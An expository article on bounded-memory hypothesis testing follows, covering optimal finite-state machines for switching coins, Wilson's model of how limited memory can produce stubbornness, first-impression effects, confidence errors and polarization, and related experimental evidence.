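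If the example coin switches with a probability of at least 24% per toss, an observer with two states does as well as one with unlimited memory. The threshold is the probability of a correct signal times that of a misleading one, here 0.6 × 0.4. With a switching probability of 24%, even a long run of heads leaves only a 60% chance that H1 will be true at the next toss, because the coin may have switched. A single tails then brings the odds back to even. If the coin switches more often, a single tails tips the odds towards H0. The last toss therefore always determines the best guess, and two states are enough to record it.

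Monte and Said also work out the best three-state machine, considering only machines that treat the two hypotheses symmetrically and never move against the evidence. Write $s$ for the switching probability. The best design for the example coin depends on it as follows:

| Switching probability per toss | Best three-state machine |
|---|---|
| Below about 9.7% | Counter that leaves its end states at random |
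| About 9.7% to 16.2% | Plain counter |
| Above about 16.2% | Uses only two states and follows the last toss |

In the first range, the best exit probability is

$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{2s}{0.24\,(1-2s)}}.$$

For a coin that switches once in 100 tosses on average, this is about 0.29, and the machine is right 65% of the time. For a coin that switches once in 1,000 tosses, it is about 0.09. The best δ is above zero when the coin can switch, unlike when it is fixed, because a machine that is too slow to leave an end state misses the change.

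When the switching probability is between 16.2% and 24%, an observer with unlimited memory can do better than the last-toss machine, but adding one state to the machine doesn't help. Forcing it to use the third state makes it slower to react and slightly worse. Adding two states can help, though the differences are small. With a switching probability of 17%, the two-state last-toss machine is right 60% of the time, a three-state plain counter 59.9% and a four-state plain counter 60.4%.

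### What counting states leaves out

A machine without a random device can extract random bits from the coin using John von Neumann's method. The machine takes tosses in pairs, reads heads-tails as 1 and tails-heads as 0, and ignores pairs that match. 1 and 0 are equally likely whatever the coin's bias. But the machine must remember the bits it has extracted, and Berg and colleagues point out that this can take a lot of memory.

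For example, an exit probability of 1/1,024 requires ten random bits in a row to be 1. The machine has to keep track of how many bits it has obtained and whether it is halfway through a pair, which takes about 30 states at each end. The five-state machine grows to about 65 states, even though a plain counter with eight states can match its error. Hellman likewise judged that setting aside part of the memory to generate random numbers is far from optimal.

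The rule also takes memory to store. A deterministic rule for 16 states and two outcomes, written as a table, has 32 entries of four bits each, or 128 bits, whereas the current state takes only four. A saturable counter needs much less, since the same instruction applies to all its middle states and only the ends need separate ones. With a clock, the rule can change at every toss, so its description may keep growing as long as the machine runs.

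## Wilson's model: how limited memory can produce biased judgement

The best machines for the Hellman–Cover problem ignore most contrary evidence once they reach an end state. A person who did the same would seem stubborn. The economist Andrea Wilson argued from this resemblance that several well-known biases in human judgement could result from making the best use of a limited memory. Her 2003 draft, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, deals mainly with two equally strong signals, like the heads and tails of the example coin. The published article of the same title, Wilson (2014), covers many kinds of signal and unequal priors.

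### A decision at an unknown time

Wilson's agent watches the coin but decides only once. At the start of each period, observation ends with probability η, called the termination probability. When it ends, the agent must choose H0 or H1, and earns 1 if the choice is right and nothing if it is wrong. If observation continues, the agent sees another toss and updates its memory state. With η = 0.01, it sees 99 tosses on average.

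The agent has $m$ memory states and a time-invariant rule, and remembers only its current state. Because it knows the rule, it can work out how likely it is to be in each state under each hypothesis when observation ends. These probabilities determine what the agent believes about the coin in each state, as the stationary distribution did for machines that run for ever.

### Why the agent keeps to the rule

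A forgetful agent can have a reason to abandon a plan that was best at the outset. If observation always ended after exactly 100 tosses, for example, some memory states might be more common near the end. An agent in one of those states could infer that little time was left and prefer to depart from the plan.

In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proposed modified multi-self consistency as a test for such plans. A rule passes if the agent can never gain by departing from it on one occasion while following it on every other, including later visits to the same state. Wilson proves that every optimal rule in this model passes.

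The proof compares a single departure with a small change to the whole rule. Let $v_j^1$ and $v_j^0$ be the agent's chances of eventually choosing correctly from state $j$ under H1 and H0. Suppose the agent is in state $i$, sees heads, and moves to state $k$ instead of state $j$, as the rule requires. Its expected gain is proportional to

$$f_i^1\,p_1\,(v_k^1-v_j^1)+f_i^0\,p_0\,(v_k^0-v_j^0),$$

where $f_i$ is the probability of being in state $i$ when observation ends, $p$ is the probability of heads, and 1 and 0 mark the hypothesis. Changing the rule so that it chooses $k$ slightly more often affects many occasions at once. But η is constant, so the values of $v$ are the same on all of them, and the total gain is the same expression multiplied by a positive number. If a single departure were worthwhile, a small change to the rule would be too, and the rule could not have been optimal.

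This argument fails if η varies over time, because the value of being in a state then depends on the date. It also fails if the agent discounts later rewards, because discounting changes the value of later decisions without changing the beliefs attached to the states.

The 2014 article treats the problem as a game in which a new player controls each memory state in each period. The players all want the same outcome, and the optimal rule is an equilibrium of their game. At an end state, the player who sees the strongest contrary evidence is indifferent between staying and leaving, so is willing to choose at random.

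### The best rule when the decision is distant

The draft's main result covers two equally strong signals, a small η and an odd number of states. In this case, the best rule is a saturable counter that starts in the middle state and has a small exit probability δ. As η approaches zero, δ also approaches zero, but more slowly.

A small δ keeps the agent out of the middle states, as before, but δ must be much larger than η, or observation will usually end before the agent can correct an early mistake. Wilson's proof uses an exit probability proportional to the square root of η. For five states and the example coin, the best value is about $1.4\sqrt{\eta}$:

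| Termination probability η | Average number of tosses | Best δ | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.13 | 22.8% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.044 | 18.6% |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 0.014 | 17.2% |
| Limit as η approaches zero | Unlimited | 0 | 16.5% |

With η = 0.0001, an agent at the wrong end takes about 290 tosses on average to start a crossing that reaches the correct end. It ignores nearly all contrary evidence in the short run, but usually has time to change its mind before the decision.

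For equal priors, the agent's expected payoff approaches $1-P^*$, or one minus the Hellman–Cover error floor.

When there are more than two kinds of signal and η is small enough, the agent acts only on the strongest signal in each direction, as Hellman and Cover's machines do. The agent still moves only to neighbouring states, even if one of these two signals is much stronger than the other.

In the general case, however, the agent may also randomize in the middle states instead of always moving on these signals. Wilson's *Supplement* to the 2014 article calls middle states "sticky" when this happens. For example, if the strongest signal for H1 is rarer than the strongest signal for H0, the agent always moves up on the H1 signal but may sometimes ignore the H0 signal in a group of middle states.

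### Stubbornness and first impressions

In state 5, the five-state agent with η = 0.0001 thinks H1 is only 83.5% likely, but it ignores 98.6% of tails. Ten tails in a row leave it there 87% of the time. An observer with unlimited memory who started from the same belief would think H0 92% likely after those ten tails. Such an observer also becomes hard to persuade eventually, but only when almost certain, whereas Wilson's agent does so once it is as confident as its memory allows.

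The order of the tosses therefore matters. If the agent starts in the middle and sees two heads, it moves to state 5, which favours H1, and four tails after that leave it there about 95% of the time. If it sees the four tails first, it moves to state 1, which favours H0, and almost always stays there through the two heads. An observer with unlimited memory would think H0 69% likely in both cases.

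First impressions fade because the agent occasionally leaves its end states. With δ = 0.014, half of their effect is gone after about 170 tosses, and almost none is left after 2,000. Recent tosses still have some effect at that point. A final run of five heads moves an agent out of state 1 about 7% of the time. Wilson proves that early evidence has more influence than recent evidence if the series is short enough, and less if it is long enough. She compares this with the importance of first impressions in job interviews and the vividness of recent events in memory.

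### Too confident, then not confident enough

When η is small, the agent's belief in state $i$ is what it would be if it remembered $i-1$ heads and $m-i$ tails. Moving up one state is like replacing one remembered tails with a heads, which changes the lead of heads over tails by two. One toss therefore changes the agent's belief as much as two tosses should. The table shows the five-state agent's belief in H1 after an opening run of heads.

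| Heads in a row | Unlimited memory | Five-state agent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 77% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 83.5% |
| 10 | 98% | 83.5% |

The agent is overconfident at first because it doesn't know that it has seen only one or two tosses. If H1 is true and η = 0.0001, it visits state 4 about 80 times on average, but only about once before first reaching an end state. Later visits often follow a fall from state 5, when the agent has seen more evidence for H1 than a single heads. The belief of 69% is correct on average over all these visits but too high for the first. After a long run of heads, the agent is underconfident because it has no state for a stronger belief.

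Signals of unequal strength produce another distortion. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time under H1 and 80% under H0, heads should multiply the odds of H1 by only 1.125, while tails should double the odds of H0. In Wilson's limit, a move on either signal changes the odds by a factor of 2.25. The agent therefore greatly overreacts when it acts on heads, the weaker signal. Wilson describes the response to tails, the stronger signal, as too small, but it is too small only relative to the response to heads, since 2.25 exceeds the correct factor of 2.

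Wilson compares these predictions with experiments in which people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one experiment, people trying to tell European from American handwriting were right 51% of the time but showed what a later review called "dramatic overconfidence". The model predicts the right direction of error, but with few memory states it predicts too little overconfidence on a task this hard. If each signal is right 51% of the time, an agent with five states is never more than 54% confident and would need at least 23 states to reach 70%.

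### Polarization

Two agents who follow the same rule can end up with beliefs that are further apart after seeing the same evidence. In the draft's example with four memory states, an agent's belief in H1 for the example coin is 23% in state 1, 40% in state 2, 60% in state 3 and 77% in state 4. One agent is in state 2 and another is in state 3, and both see tails, heads, heads.

The first agent drops to state 1 and probably ignores both heads, so its belief in H1 falls from 40% to 23%. The second drops to state 2 and then climbs through state 3 to state 4, so its belief rises from 60% to 77%. Observers with unlimited memory and the same starting beliefs would both have raised their belief in H1, to 50% and 69%.

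Balanced evidence can also make agents' beliefs diverge. Suppose two agents with five memory states start in states 2 and 4 and see two heads and two tails. In two of the six possible orders, each agent probably ends up at the end state nearest its starting state. In each of the other four, one agent becomes more extreme and the other returns to where it began. Divergence is more likely for agents that start closer to the ends, and it becomes very unlikely as the number of memory states grows.

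Wilson offers this as an explanation for a well-known experiment on the death penalty. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment from 151 students. They showed both groups two purported studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one that it does not. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and afterwards reported holding that view more strongly.

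The model reproduces the divergence but not the way it came about. Lord and colleagues found that the students judged the results and methods of the unwelcome study more harshly. Wilson's agents agree about what each report shows and how reliable it is, but they fail to act on some reports. The order of the reports is also crucial in the model. If agents start in states 2 and 4 and receive one report favouring each side, only those whose favourable report comes first become more extreme. The others move to the middle state and back.

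Later work suggests that the effect is less general than the 1979 result implied. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people again favoured essays that agreed with them. The attitude changes that people reported on capital punishment showed polarization, which was generally stronger among those with extreme views. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes between people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who start out neutral and form a moderate view. Only the first change is polarization in the usual sense, and it was "real but infrequent". Guess and Coppock (2020), who also replicated the 1979 experiment, found no evidence in three survey experiments that contrary information strengthens people's existing views.

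Infrequent polarization is compatible with Wilson's model, in which divergence depends on the starting states and the order of the evidence. But infrequent polarization also leaves less to explain, and theories without a fixed number of memory states can explain it too. For example, *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011) derives belief polarization from a model in which thinking takes effort.

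### When one signal is almost conclusive

Most of Wilson's results describe what happens as η approaches zero. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, keeps η fixed and finds a more extreme kind of stubbornness. If one signal is close enough to conclusive, an agent with at least three states should move from any state to the lowest one when it sees that signal, and never leave. If the signal was misleading, later evidence cannot correct the mistake. Hu calls this "information stubbornness".

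A two-state machine shows why this doesn't contradict Wilson. Suppose the coin is fair under H0 but lands tails once in 100,000 tosses under H1. The machine starts by guessing H1 and switches to H0 at the first tails. With η = 0.01, the chance of a misleading tails before the decision is about 1 in 1,000 if H1 is true. Staying at H0 for good is best, because a machine that sometimes switched back on heads could correct such mistakes but would lose more by switching back when H0 is true.

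With η = 0.0001, the chance of a misleading tails under H1 rises to 9%. A machine that never switches back is wrong 4.6% of the time on average, but one that switches back on about one in 330 heads is wrong only 0.3% of the time. Wilson keeps the coin fixed and makes the decision more distant, so it becomes almost certain that the agent will see a misleading signal before deciding, whereas Hu keeps η fixed and makes misleading signals rarer until the agent has almost no need to guard against them.

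Hu also tests Wilson's result that the agent ignores all but the strongest signals. Ignoring very weak signals is still best in Hu's setting for any η. But if two signals favour H1 almost equally strongly and a third proves H0, the agent may act on both signals for H1, even when the decision is very distant.

Other changes to the model alter which memory states the agent is stubborn in. In *Learning with Bounded Memory in Games* (Monte, 2014), a player with limited memory faces a better-informed opponent and randomizes only in the middle states. Wilson also assumes that the true hypothesis never changes, as *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) notes. When it can change, as in Monte and Said's model, ignoring contrary evidence does more harm.

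### Memory that fades

In a different model of limited memory, people give recent news too much weight. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, consider someone who forecasts a fluctuating series without knowing its long-run average. The forecaster sees the current value exactly but has only a noisy memory of the past. A more precise memory carries a larger penalty, but the memory is otherwise designed as well as possible.

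The forecaster never learns the average exactly, however long the series runs. The forecaster remembers earlier values imprecisely, so the latest value has too much influence on the estimated average and therefore on the forecast. The overreaction is strongest when successive values are nearly unrelated and the latest one should hardly affect the forecast. With suitably chosen parameters, the model by Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues produces roughly the overreaction that a separate team measured in the laboratory.

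Wilson's agent can keep its current state unchanged indefinitely, so it protects good evidence by ignoring new tosses. The forecaster's memory picks up noise every period, so ignoring new information would not preserve it. Their tasks also differ, since Wilson's agent chooses once between two hypotheses, while the forecaster must estimate an average and make a new forecast every period. Limited memory alone therefore doesn't determine whether people should react too little or too much to new information.

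### Evidence from the laboratory

No published laboratory experiment appears to have tested Wilson's updating rule. The closest evidence concerns the assumption that people economize on memory states. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two options. The first option a person tried always paid 0.65, and the other paid a fixed amount that was equally likely to be 0, 0.65 or 1. The best strategy is to try the second option at once and return to the first only if the second pays nothing. In its general form, this strategy requires four states.

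Fewer than half of the participants behaved optimally in a typical task when they had to remember their own choices and payoffs. When a computer kept track for them, as many as 90% did. Adding a distraction made the task harder but had no systematic effect on their strategies, which suggests that people used simpler strategies because of the burden of keeping track, not because of difficulty in general. The experiment supports the idea that memory states are burdensome to maintain, but participants learned an option's value immediately from its payoffs, so they never had to combine many weak signals as Wilson's agent does.

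Wilson's model makes a prediction that experimenters could test without knowing how many memory states people have. For small η, the exit probability is proportional to the square root of η. Once they have made up their minds, people who expect about 100 tosses before a decision should therefore respond to contrary evidence about ten times as often as people who expect 10,000. Wilson suggests that participants in existing experiments show strong biases partly because they don't expect to make a decision that matters to them for a long time, if ever. Varying the termination probability would test this directly.
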